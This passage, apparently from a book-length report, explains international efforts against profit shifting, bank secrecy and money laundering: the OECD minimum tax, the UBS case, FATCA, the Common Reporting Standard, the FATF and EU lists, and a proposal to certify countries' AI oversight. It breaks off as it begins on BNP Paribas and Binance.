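The average is above 15 per cent, so a tax on the pooled profits may collect nothing more, although the OECD rules would have required a top-up of 10 in the haven. The group can avoid that top-up if the haven has no domestic top-up tax. A haven that mostly hosts US companies therefore again has a reason not to have one. It cannot tax only the non-US groups, because the OECD recognises a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike.

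Critics go too far when they conclude that the reform "remains largely ineffective" (IPS Journal, *It's time to settle up*). US firms accounted for 32 per cent of shifted profit in 2023, so the rules still cover the firms behind the other two-thirds, and US groups must still pay in havens with a domestic top-up tax. But the gap could widen if havens repeal those taxes or if other countries obtain the same exemption.

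Foreign groups could also move their headquarters to the United States, the reverse of the inversions that Congress spent years trying to stop. Macfarlanes expects this to interest only a minority, because the US tax system is complex and companies reportedly find it impossible to leave. The OECD's members have promised to review the evidence by 2029 for such moves and for growing profits in havens without a top-up tax. They have committed to act on any substantial risks they find, but have not said how.

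### Revenue and firms' responses since 2024

It is too early to say how much profit the tax has kept out of havens. The longest data series on profit shifting ends in 2023, the year before the tax began, and the first returns were not due until June 2026, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. An early British government forecast put the revenue at more than £2 billion a year, but it covered the whole system before the American exemption.

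Britain's share may now be smaller. Many US groups own other foreign subsidiaries through a British holding company, and under the original rules Britain could have collected the top-up tax on those subsidiaries' profits. Under the exemption it no longer can, even if the US tax leaves those profits taxed below the minimum rate.

The best evidence so far is therefore about governments. The number of governments that adopted the tax, including those of havens, suggests that the threat of losing revenue to other countries worked, but it does not show that firms have stopped shifting profit.

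### Pillar One and the United Nations

The plan to reallocate taxing rights, Pillar One, has gone much less well. It would let countries with many customers tax part of the profit of the largest and most profitable multinationals. A&M Tax, a consultancy, reports that the talks made no progress in 2025 and that the deadlines for signing and ratifying the treaty have passed. It blames the complexity of the rules and disagreement over who would gain revenue. Some governments have turned to digital services taxes instead.

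Pillar Two could start without the United States because each country put the tax into its own law, whereas Pillar One depends on a treaty. In October 2026 the participating countries asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner, 2026, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where they have a majority. In 2024 UN members voted 125 to 9, with 46 abstentions, to go ahead with a framework convention on tax cooperation, according to Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026). The United States voted against it, and most European countries abstained. Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* reports that the United States left the talks in February 2025.

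The sixth round of talks on a UN tax convention opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026. In taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, the Kenya-based tax lawyer Lyla Latif explains that the convention could let countries tax online business with users in their territory, even if the seller has no fixed establishment there. One of two planned protocols would cover digital services. But Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), the campaign group's running account of the talks, reports Pakistan's complaint that the latest draft grants no right to tax.

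The General Assembly is due to vote in September 2027. A simple majority would be enough to adopt the text, but Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* points out that the UN cannot force countries to apply it. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, sees an advantage in the American absence, since US companies must follow local rules wherever they want to do business. But US pressure can still make a country drop those rules, as happened with Canada's digital services tax.

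### Reaching the profit

Firms had moved taxable profit to tax havens, while their parent companies and most of their staff and customers stayed elsewhere. Under the minimum tax's original rules, the haven, the parent's country or any other adopting country where the group operated could collect the top-up tax. Since 2026, only the haven can collect it from US groups, and the United States applies its own minimum taxes.

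The share of profits being shifted began its long rise around 1980, and the first minimum taxes came about 44 years later, in 2024. The OECD's work took up the last 11 of those years. An effective response may take even longer, since there is no good evidence yet that firms have changed their behavior. The United States won the G7's support for an exemption less than six months after its withdrawal.

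The rules still worked if a country refused to join, because other countries would collect the money in its place, but not if that country could punish them for collecting it. The other G7 governments apparently preferred losing some revenue from US groups to facing section 899, and they kept the tax for everyone else. A US group now pays the top-up on its haven profits only if the haven itself decides to charge it, whereas under the original rules the group would have paid either way.

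## UBS and the end of Swiss banking secrecy

Apple reported its profits and argued about which country could tax them, whereas people with hidden bank accounts don't report the income at all. Their tax evasion is illegal, and it works only if the bank keeps the account secret. For decades, Swiss law required banks to do this.

### What Swiss law protected

Article 47 of the 1934 Swiss Banking Act makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal anything about a client. An older version set a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The maximum is now five years, according to Swissinfo's *Are Swiss banks still home to dirty money*.

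Swiss banking secrecy was more useful to foreigners because Switzerland usually didn't lift it when another country's tax authority asked. It could refuse because Swiss law treats tax evasion and tax fraud differently. As Law.asia's *Swiss banking secrecy* explains, leaving income off a tax return is evasion, which is not a crime in Switzerland, while deliberate deception is fraud, which is. Switzerland helped foreign prosecutors only with fraud. In its 1996 tax treaty with the United States, it likewise promised bank records only in cases of "tax fraud and the like".

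An American who left a Swiss account off his tax return broke American law, but the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), could not get the bank's records. Suppose his account held $10 million and earned 5 per cent a year, and his US tax rate was 35 per cent.

$$\$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.35 = \$175{,}000\ \text{of tax evaded each year}$$

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, earned about 1 per cent a year on such accounts, or $100,000 in this example. The client could pay that and still be better off.

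### How UBS kept its American clients hidden

In 2001 UBS joined a US programme for foreign banks. The banks agreed to report American clients who held American securities, and in return did not have to name their non-American clients. *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes two obvious gaps in the programme. An American client could avoid being reported by selling his American securities and buying foreign ones, or by putting the account in the name of a foreign company.

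In 2001 UBS's clients sold more than $2 billion of American securities, and at least 250 of them opened new accounts in the names of offshore companies, trusts or foundations. UBS treated these accounts as foreign even though it knew that Americans owned the money. In November 2002 it assured clients by letter that their information was "as safe as ever" and that pressure on its American offices would change nothing.

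By 2008 UBS estimated that it held $17.9 billion in about 20,000 Swiss accounts for American clients, and that 19,000 of the accounts were undeclared. In October 2005 the undeclared accounts held 18.5 billion Swiss francs, compared with 2.6 billion in the declared ones, and had brought in about eight times as much revenue that year.

UBS also sent bankers from Switzerland to find more clients in the United States, at art fairs, concerts and yacht races. Prosecutors alleged about 3,800 such trips in 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009). That figure looks too high, because a former UBS banker told Senate investigators that 80 to 85 bankers worked on the American market and typically made four to six trips a year each, or about 320 to 510 in total. The prosecutors may have been counting meetings with clients.

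### The whistleblower and the summons

The former banker was Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had worked for UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005. In 2007 he voluntarily gave the Senate investigators documents and testimony. US authorities arrested him in 2008, and that June he pleaded guilty to helping a property developer, Igor Olenicoff, hide $200 million and evade $7.2 million in tax. He went to prison, and in 2012 the IRS paid him a $104 million reward for his information.

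Switzerland could punish people who leaked bank data only if it could get hold of them. Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist at HSBC's Swiss bank, took data on more than 106,000 clients in 2008. A Swiss court sentenced him to five years in prison, but Swissinfo reports that France and Spain refused to extradite him.

On 30 June 2008 the US government asked a federal court in Florida to let it serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about people whose names the authorities don't yet know. The court agreed the next day. This was the first time the United States had tried to force a Swiss bank to name its American clients. The government eventually demanded the identities of 52,000 account holders, though UBS said it still had only 19,000 undeclared accounts.

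UBS was in a weak position because it had a large American business, including the brokerage Paine Webber, bought in 2000. US authorities had also held one of its senior Swiss bankers as a witness while he was travelling through Florida. In February 2009 UBS admitted helping clients to hide money and agreed to pay $780 million. Crook's *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges* divides this into $380 million of profits and $400 million of lost US tax. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if UBS kept to the terms.

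UBS also immediately handed over data on about 250 accounts, on the orders of Switzerland's financial regulator. The regulator evidently thought a criminal trial of the country's largest bank would be worse than exposing those clients.

### How 52,000 accounts became 4,450

The Swiss government still opposed the summons for the other names. It told the Florida court that Swiss law prohibited UBS from handing them over, which meant UBS would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

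The two governments settled in August 2009. Under the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*, the United States would drop the summons and instead request information on about 4,450 accounts under the tax treaty. Switzerland promised to process the request within a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* (2009), the United States kept the right to go back to court if it got far fewer names than it expected.

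In January 2010 a Swiss court ruling nearly ended the agreement. The court ruled for a client who had not declared her account, because the treaty's phrase "tax fraud and the like" did not cover a mere failure to declare, however large the sum. The government could not change the treaty through an informal agreement, so it turned the agreement into a formal one that extended the phrase to continued and serious tax evasion. Parliament approved this in June. The lower house voted 81 to 61, with 53 abstentions, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010).

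By mid-November 2010 Switzerland had sent the United States data on about 4,000 accounts, and the IRS withdrew the summons for good. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Switzerland and the United States* (2010) adds that some of the remaining cases were still under appeal.

The threat of disclosure probably led more Americans to come forward than the disclosures did. The IRS offered reduced penalties to those who did so before it learned their names. Someone whose account had peaked at $1 million would pay $200,000, plus back taxes, interest and a further penalty on the unpaid tax. If the IRS found him first, the penalty for wilfully failing to report the account could be $500,000 for each year. The offer was due to end in September 2009, but Switzerland did not publish the criteria for choosing the 4,450 accounts until November, so clients had to decide without knowing whether their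 accounts would be included.

Bloomberg News' *IRS Drops UBS Secret Account Demands* reports that 18,000 Americans had come forward by November 2010, including thousands with accounts at other banks. Those who stayed silent often escaped punishment. A February 2014 Senate report, quoted in beSpacific's *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2014), criticized the Justice Department for not holding accountable the vast majority of the 4,700 UBS clients whose names it had received.

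### Wegelin

Some of UBS's clients changed banks. Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, founded in 1741, opened dozens of undeclared accounts for Americans in 2008 and 2009. Its staff pointed out that Wegelin, unlike UBS, had no offices abroad and was therefore less vulnerable to American pressure.

They had overlooked how Wegelin paid its clients in dollars. It used a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank holds at another to make payments in a foreign country. Wegelin's was at a UBS branch in Connecticut. US prosecutors filed a claim against the money in it in February 2012, and a court ordered the forfeiture of $16.2 million that April. (Access to dollar payments mattered even more in the later cases of BNP Paribas and Binance.)

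Wegelin was the first foreign bank that the United States indicted for helping Americans evade tax. It at first refused to appear in court, then pleaded guilty in January 2013. The bank helped hide about $1.5 billion and paid a total of about $74 million, including an earlier forfeiture, according to *Swiss Bank Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court For Conspiring To Evade Taxes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

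Wegelin had already sold its non-American business to the Swiss bank Raiffeisen, and announced that it would stop operating as a bank once the case was over (Swissinfo's *Wegelin private bank pleads guilty*). It had managed about $25 billion in 2010, so the indictment probably did it much more damage than the fine. The three client advisers whom prosecutors charged lived in Switzerland, and US authorities had not arrested them by the time the bank was sentenced.

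### FATCA and the 30 per cent

Prosecuting banks one at a time was slow, and clients could move to another bank in the meantime. In March 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which applied to foreign banks everywhere.

Under section 1471 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code, a foreign bank must find out which of its accounts belong to Americans, including accounts in the name of foreign companies that Americans own. Each year it must report the owner's name, address and taxpayer number, the account balance, and the money going in and out. An individual's deposit accounts are generally exempt if they hold no more than $50,000 in total at the bank. If local secrecy law prevents the report, the bank must ask the client to waive the law's protection, and must close the account if the client refuses.

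A bank that won't do this loses 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, mainly interest and dividends. The payer deducts the tax before the money leaves the country, so the IRS does not need to collect it from the foreign bank. It applies to payments the bank receives for any of its clients, most of whom may have nothing to do with the United States.

Suppose a Swiss bank earns $10 million a year from undeclared American clients and receives $100 million a year in American interest and dividends on behalf of all its clients.

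$$\text{Cost of refusing: } 0.30 \times \$100\ \text{million} = \$30\ \text{million}$$

The bank would have to give up $30 million to protect $10 million, or pass the loss on to clients who could easily move to a competitor. It would refuse only if its undeclared business earned more than the 30 per cent withheld from its American payments. A bank could try to avoid the withholding by receiving the payments through another bank that complies, so the law also requires complying banks to withhold 30 per cent when they pass American payments on to banks that don't comply.

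Many governments then signed agreements with the United States that let their banks comply without breaking local law. Switzerland joined in 2014, the year the withholding began.

FATCA changed banks' behavior more than it improved tax collection. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the IRS struggled to match banks' reports with tax returns because many taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong. It also found that some banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. The number of Americans giving up their citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, which GAO attributes partly to these difficulties. Congress's forecasters had expected the law to raise only about $1 billion a year by 2019, while a 2006 estimate put the tax lost to individuals' offshore evasion at $40–70 billion a year.

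### The Common Reporting Standard

Once Swiss banks were reporting American clients, other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks in each participating country identify clients who are tax residents elsewhere and report their accounts to the local tax authority, which automatically sends the data to the client's home country once a year. The German authorities, for example, now learn about a German resident's Swiss account without first having to suspect the account holder.

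The Standard has no equivalent of the 30 per cent tax, but most countries had a good reason to join because they received data about their own residents in return. Banks and governments had also already done some of the hardest work for FATCA. Banks had built systems to identify foreign clients, and governments had made exceptions to their secrecy laws.

Havens with little or no income tax had less use for the data, and Switzerland had an industry to protect, but they joined under pressure. Swissinfo recounts that if Switzerland refused, it risked being blacklisted, having its tax treaties suspended and being marginalised in world capital markets. It joined in 2017, first sent data in 2018, and now exchanges data with more than 120 countries. Swiss residents keep their banking secrecy because the Standard covers only clients who live abroad.

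### Whether hidden wealth fell

An earlier international effort mostly led account holders to move their money. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened havens with sanctions unless they signed treaties to exchange bank information, and the havens signed more than 300 that year. Under these treaties, a tax authority had to ask about a particular person, which was difficult if it didn't know the account existed.

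Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman tested the effect of these treaties in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014). They used data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much each country's residents held in each haven's banks. They compared how deposits changed after a country and a haven signed a treaty with how they changed between pairs that had none. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, would be expected to reduce French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 per cent. But total deposits in havens hardly changed, because havens with few treaties gained what the others lost.

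Automatic exchange seems to have had a larger effect. The OECD working paper *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) associates it with a 22 per cent fall in foreigners' deposits in those centres. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates a fall of about 12 per cent and finds signs that some of the money went to the United States.

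The data in all three studies have two weaknesses. They assign a deposit to the country of its immediate owner, so a Frenchman's account in the name of a Panamanian company counts as Panamanian, and they leave out shares and bonds, which make up most offshore wealth. A fall in deposits also doesn't show whether the owners paid their taxes or found a better hiding place.

The EU Tax Observatory, a Paris research institute that Zucman directs, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (2023) that households held offshore wealth equal to about 12 per cent of world GDP in 2022, and that about 27 per cent of this wealth escaped tax.

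$$12\% \times 0.27 \approx 3.2\%\ \text{of world GDP}$$

A decade earlier, offshore wealth was about 10 per cent of world GDP and most of it was undeclared. On these figures, untaxed offshore wealth shrank by about two-thirds relative to the world economy, even though people kept as much money offshore as before. The 27 per cent figure is the least certain because it depends on assumptions about how well banks comply, but the fall is so large that there would probably still be one even if that figure were considerably wrong.

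### America, property and crypto-assets

The United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under its FATCA agreements it sends some countries data on the interest their residents earn at American banks, but it does not send account balances or identify the people behind shell companies. No other country is in a position to demand more by threatening American banks with a 30 per cent tax. The Tax Justice Network ranked the United States first for enabling financial secrecy in 2025, ahead of Switzerland in second place, mainly because the American financial market is so large.

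Hong Kong has overtaken Switzerland as the largest centre for wealth from abroad, according to a 2026 report by Boston Consulting Group. This is weak evidence that clients are moving their money to avoid the Standard, because Hong Kong applies it too.

The Standard also left out property, since it covers only financial accounts. *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) estimates that purchases of British property through companies in tax havens rose by £16–19 billion between 2013 and 2016, when the Standard arrived. From this it calculates that about a quarter of the money that left havens worldwide went into property. The worldwide figure is a bold extrapolation from one country's data, but the British increase is well documented.

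The original Standard also did not cover most crypto-assets, because people could hold them without a bank. In 2022 the OECD approved a separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which requires trading platforms and brokers to identify their customers and report their transactions. Platforms in the EU and Britain had to start collecting the data on 1 January 2026, and tax authorities there are due to first exchange it in 2027. Switzerland postponed its start until 2027 at the earliest, and the United States is due to join in 2029 under the OECD's schedule. Even then, no platform will report people who keep crypto-assets in their own digital wallets and trade directly with each other.

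### Reaching the account holders

UBS's clients moved their money, or only the name on the account, to a place where the bank could not disclose who they were. But the clients stayed in the United States, where the IRS could fine them and prosecutors could charge them once they had the names. UBS also had its American business there, and even Wegelin had an account in Connecticut.

The United States could therefore act against the banks without Swiss consent, but it got most of the UBS client names only after the Swiss parliament had agreed. Other countries had less power over Swiss banks and did not receive regular account data until 2018.

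UBS got around the 2001 reporting rules for about seven years, until it stopped serving undeclared American clients in mid-2008. Swiss banking secrecy protected foreign tax evaders for much longer. Switzerland first exchanged account data automatically with other countries in 2018, 84 years after the 1934 law but only ten years after the first American summons.

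## Blacklists and grey lists of countries

Governments publish blacklists to press other countries to change rules that help foreigners hide money or avoid tax. Switzerland agreed to exchange account data automatically partly to stay off one. The best known are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists on money laundering and the European Union's list on tax. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a similar system for AI.

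### How the FATF judges a country

The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries founded the FATF in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. The FATF later added standards against the financing of terrorism. It now has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards. According to FATF (2026), the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

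There are 40 standards, called recommendations. Countries must make money laundering a crime, for example, and banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Authorities must also be able to find out who really owns a company. This last requirement matters most for jurisdiction shopping, because a shell company hides money only as long as its owner stays unknown.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), describes how countries review one another. A team of about five legal, financial and police experts from other countries spends around ten working days in the country under review. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting and decide its final contents.

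The reviewers check both a country's laws and whether they work. Monaco met 39 of the 40 recommendations on paper by December 2024, according to Monaco Tribune's *FATF* (2025). The FATF still kept Monaco on the grey list until October 2026, because it also wanted the country to help its prosecutors and seize more suspicious property.

The FATF updates its two lists every February, June and October. A country on the grey list has serious weaknesses but has promised to fix them by agreed deadlines. The blacklist, which has three members, is for countries that have made too little progress or won't cooperate. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, the FATF wants banks to make extra checks on business with Myanmar. It also wants governments to restrict Iranian banks from opening branches abroad and to end all correspondent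 relationships with North Korean banks.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. FATF removed four in October, which leaves 18 on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

To get off the grey list, a country must complete its action plan and then pass an on-site inspection. Syria and Yemen had substantially completed their plans by June 2014, but inspectors could not visit safely, so both are still listed. A country that misses its deadlines risks tougher measures. In March 2022, when Panama was more than a year past its deadlines, the FATF warned that it might urge all countries to make extra checks on Panamanian business (FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*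 (2022)). Panama left the list in 2023. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that Vietnam received a similar warning in October 2026.

### Why banks react to a list without penalties

The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it tells them not to drop whole classes of customers. Many banks drop them anyway, because a listing makes their business less valuable to the bank.

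Suppose a London bank earns $100,000 a year from an account it runs for a small bank abroad. It spends $40,000 a year checking the payments. It also runs a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of missing something that leads to a $50 million fine, which is an expected cost of $25,000. If the small bank's country goes on the grey list and both costs double, the account starts to lose money:

$$\text{Before: } 100{,}000 - 40{,}000 - 25{,}000 = \$35{,}000$$

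$$\text{After: } 100{,}000 - 80{,}000 - 50{,}000 = -\$30{,}000$$

The London bank will raise its fees or close the account. The small bank may have done nothing wrong, but its customers will pay more to send money abroad and can complain to their own government.

Software makes the reaction more abrupt. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks screen payments with automated country-risk ratings, which they usually update only when the FATF publishes its list. A payment that used to go through automatically may then have to wait for an employee to review it.

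Some governments also write the lists into law. According to a notice from ICAEW (2022), a British accountants' body, from 29 March 2022 Britain's legal list of high-risk countries mirrored both FATF lists, and British banks had to make extra checks on customers from those countries. The EU has a list of countries with a high risk of money laundering, separate from its tax list, and normally adds grey-listed countries to it.

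In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors treat the FATF's list as information about risk and move their business elsewhere, and that governments change their laws to get that business back. She calls this process market enforcement. She found that listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard. Her account also suggests that a list should fail when a country has little foreign banking left to lose, as was the case with North Korea, which has been on the blacklist for years.

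### The United Arab Emirates, 2020–2024

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had much more at stake, since Dubai is a major financial centre. The FATF adopted a highly critical evaluation of the country in February 2020. Over the next two years the UAE fully or largely addressed more than half of the main recommendations, but the FATF still put it on the grey list in March 2022.

The FATF's statement made seven demands:

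- Send more requests to other countries for help with investigations.
- Understand how laundering risks differ among businesses outside banking.
- Get banks and other businesses to file more and better reports of suspicious transactions.
- Work out in more detail how criminals could misuse companies registered there.
- Give the unit that analyses those reports more staff and money.
- Investigate and prosecute more laundering cases.
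- Find and stop people who evade sanctions.

Most of these required results, not just new laws. The UAE set up an executive office against money laundering and a special court for financial crime, according to Investment International, and issued new guidelines for banks and other businesses. Asian Lite's *UAE removed from FATF grey list* reports that the UAE completed all 15 recommendations in its action plan, which evidently split the work into more items than the public statement did. The FATF removed the UAE on 23 February 2024, after less than two years. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 (Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024)).

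The economic harm from the listing is hard to see. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *UAE Removed From Watchdog’s Dirty Money List in Fast Turnaround* (2024) said removal could lower fees between banks and make currency transactions smoother, which implies the listing had caused some friction. But foreign direct investment in the UAE rose to about $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, according to the UN trade body UNCTAD. These figures show no sign that investors stayed away, though high oil prices and Russian money that arrived after the invasion of Ukraine may have hidden a loss.

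The evidence that the UAE changed its institutions is stronger than the evidence that criminals stopped using it. *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation published by a group of news organisations in May 2024, used leaked property records and found alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of Dubai property. Most of the records dated from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the reforms. The European Parliament was also unconvinced, and in April 2024 it blocked the UAE's removal from the EU's high-risk list. The EU did not remove the country until 2025.

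Monaco's convictions for money laundering rose from 3 in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*, after the country created an offence of "presumed" money laundering that made prosecution easier. Monaco joined the grey list only in June 2024, so the listing may not explain all of the rise. Monaco's minister of state said that the listing had slowed some transfers and investments, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Finance.ua's *Монако та ще три країни виключили із «сірого списку» відмивання грошей*.

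### How much listing costs

The most widely cited estimate is that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP. It comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. The paper uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been grey-listed. It compares each listed country's inflows around the time of its listing with the inflows expected without it.

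Many other things affect inflows, such as US interest rates and a country's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select those that best predicted either inflows or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

The 7.6 per cent is a share of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion a quarter, so it would lose

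$$0.076 \times \$25\ \text{billion} = \$1.9\ \text{billion a quarter}$$

The loss applies to the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The estimate falls to 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side and rises to 8.2 per cent with four. The quarters around a listing make up only 0.7 per cent of the data.

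The bigger difficulty is that the FATF lists countries because they have problems, and investors may be reacting to those problems rather than to the listing. The period also starts before the listing, so the estimate includes investors who left after a bad evaluation. It is therefore better evidence of the effect of the whole episode than of the listing alone.

Lagarda and Verastegui try to separate the two, using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed. With a similar method, they find that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million in the same example. They also find a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent at the moment of publication, when banks update their software. After a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returns, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

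These smaller figures seem more credible as estimates of the list's effect, though they also depend on the choice of controls. Without controls, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They find the effect mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries open to trade and foreign capital.

Earlier results vary widely. Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by 15–16 per cent, but only ten of her 39 countries had been grey-listed. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found in 2016 that the rest of the world sent 7–10 per cent fewer payments to listed countries. Robert Kudrle studied 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect. Havens may not respond like other countries, since a client who wants secrecy may not mind a bank's bad reputation.

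None of these studies measures money laundering. Some of the missing money may have moved to channels that official statistics don't record, and Kida and Paetzold find a slight rise in unexplained flows when a country is listed.

### The EU's list of tax havens

The EU published its first list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions in December 2017. The list included 17 places, among them Panama, South Korea and the UAE, but the EU removed eight of the 17 the next month after they promised reforms. The Council, where member states' governments meet, now updates the list twice a year.

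The main criteria for staying off the EU's blacklist are that a country exchanges tax information with other countries, avoids tax regimes that the EU considers harmful, and carries out the OECD's measures against profit shifting. A zero tax rate alone doesn't put a country on the list, but a country without corporate tax must make sure that companies registered there have some real activity, such as staff and premises. Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Jersey passed laws to enforce this around the end of 2018, so the threat of listing changed what havens required of companies.

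The EU's penalties for listed countries are weak. Each member state has agreed to choose at least one of four tax measures to apply to business with these countries, such as a withholding tax or a refusal to let companies deduct payments sent there. The EU also restricts routing some of its funds through listed countries.

In October 2025 the EU's blacklist had 11 jurisdictions: American Samoa, Anguilla, Fiji, Guam, Palau, Panama, Russia, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. Three are US territories, but the EU has never listed the United States itself, which has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Nor has it listed any member state, because the list covers only countries outside the EU. Oxfam argued in 2019 that Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would fail the EU's own criteria. In 2021 the European Parliament called the system "confusing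 and ineffective" and wanted the Council to screen member states too.

The Council replies that it uses the list to encourage reform through dialogue, not to name and shame. It also points out that member states already have to follow EU tax law, and that a separate group of officials has examined their tax regimes since 1998. That is a fair reason for treating members differently, but the list can't do much about profit shifting to countries it leaves out, and by Hodge's calculation most of the tax that EU countries lost to profit shifting went to other EU countries.

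The FATF kept Bulgaria, an EU member, on its grey list from 2023 to 2026, but it has never grey-listed the United States. Russia is on neither FATF list, even though the FATF suspended its membership in February 2023 (Vesti.ru's *FATF*). Poor countries do badly under the same standards. At the FATF's October 2026 meeting, its president said that 84 per cent of the results in evaluations of the least developed countries showed low effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). The FATF has agreed to adapt its assessments for these countries. At the same meeting, it adopted a new evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December.

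### Certifying countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets an international standard. They drew on the FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping. Like the FATF, the organization would judge each country's system and leave the country to supervise its own firms.

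The proposal's main addition is a legal penalty. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. They could also ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries. A country might have to apply both bans to keep its own certificate. The FATF mostly leaves banks to decide how to treat a grey-listed country, whereas customs officers and export authorities would have to enforce these bans.

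The two bans would remove much of a firm's reason to move to a lenient country, because it would lose its customers and its supply of new chips. The import ban looks much harder to enforce than the export ban. A customs officer can't tell from a machine part whether an AI system helped to design it, and an online service doesn't pass through customs. The export ban would not affect chips that a country already had. Both bans would also require governments to act against powerful countries that failed the test, which neither the FATF nor the EU has often done.

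Governments have not created such an organization. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can certify a country. The closest thing to the export penalty was a US rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. The next administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. The rule relied on American judgments about each country, with no shared standard that a country could meet to get better access.

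### Pressure through the banks

Criminals and tax evaders moved money and company ownership to countries that carried out few checks. The countries could not move, and their banks still needed accounts at banks in London, New York and other large centres to make international payments.

The FATF's members could put pressure on a listed country through foreign banks, which could charge it more or close its accounts. This pressure was weaker on countries that did little business with foreign banks, and the members rarely used it against the most powerful countries. The EU could tax payments to the havens on its list, but the list left out the havens inside the EU.

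The UAE was removed from the grey list four years after its critical evaluation. The FATF was founded in 1989 and issued its first blacklist in 2000. These dates show how long governments took to act, but there is no good evidence yet of when, or whether, money launderers changed their behavior.

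## BNP Paribas, Binance and the reach of US law

US prosecutors reached Wegelin, which had no American office, through its dollar account in Connecticut. Most banks that do much business in dollars depend on an American account. The United States can use these accounts to punish foreigners for business that is legal in their own countries, as it did with the French bank BNP Paribas. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a harder test of how far US law reaches because it needed American banks much less and claimed to have no headquarters in any country.

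### One payment from Khartoum to Singapore

Suppose a company in Sudan owes $1 million to a manufacturer in Singapore. A dollar in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so a payment changes what banks owe one another. The company's bank in Khartoum and the manufacturer's bank in Singapore have no accounts with each other, so the payment has to pass through other banks.

Correspondent accounts like Wegelin's make that connection. The Khartoum bank has a dollar account at a bank in Geneva. The Geneva and Singapore banks both have dollar accounts at a bank in New York. The payment then takes four steps:

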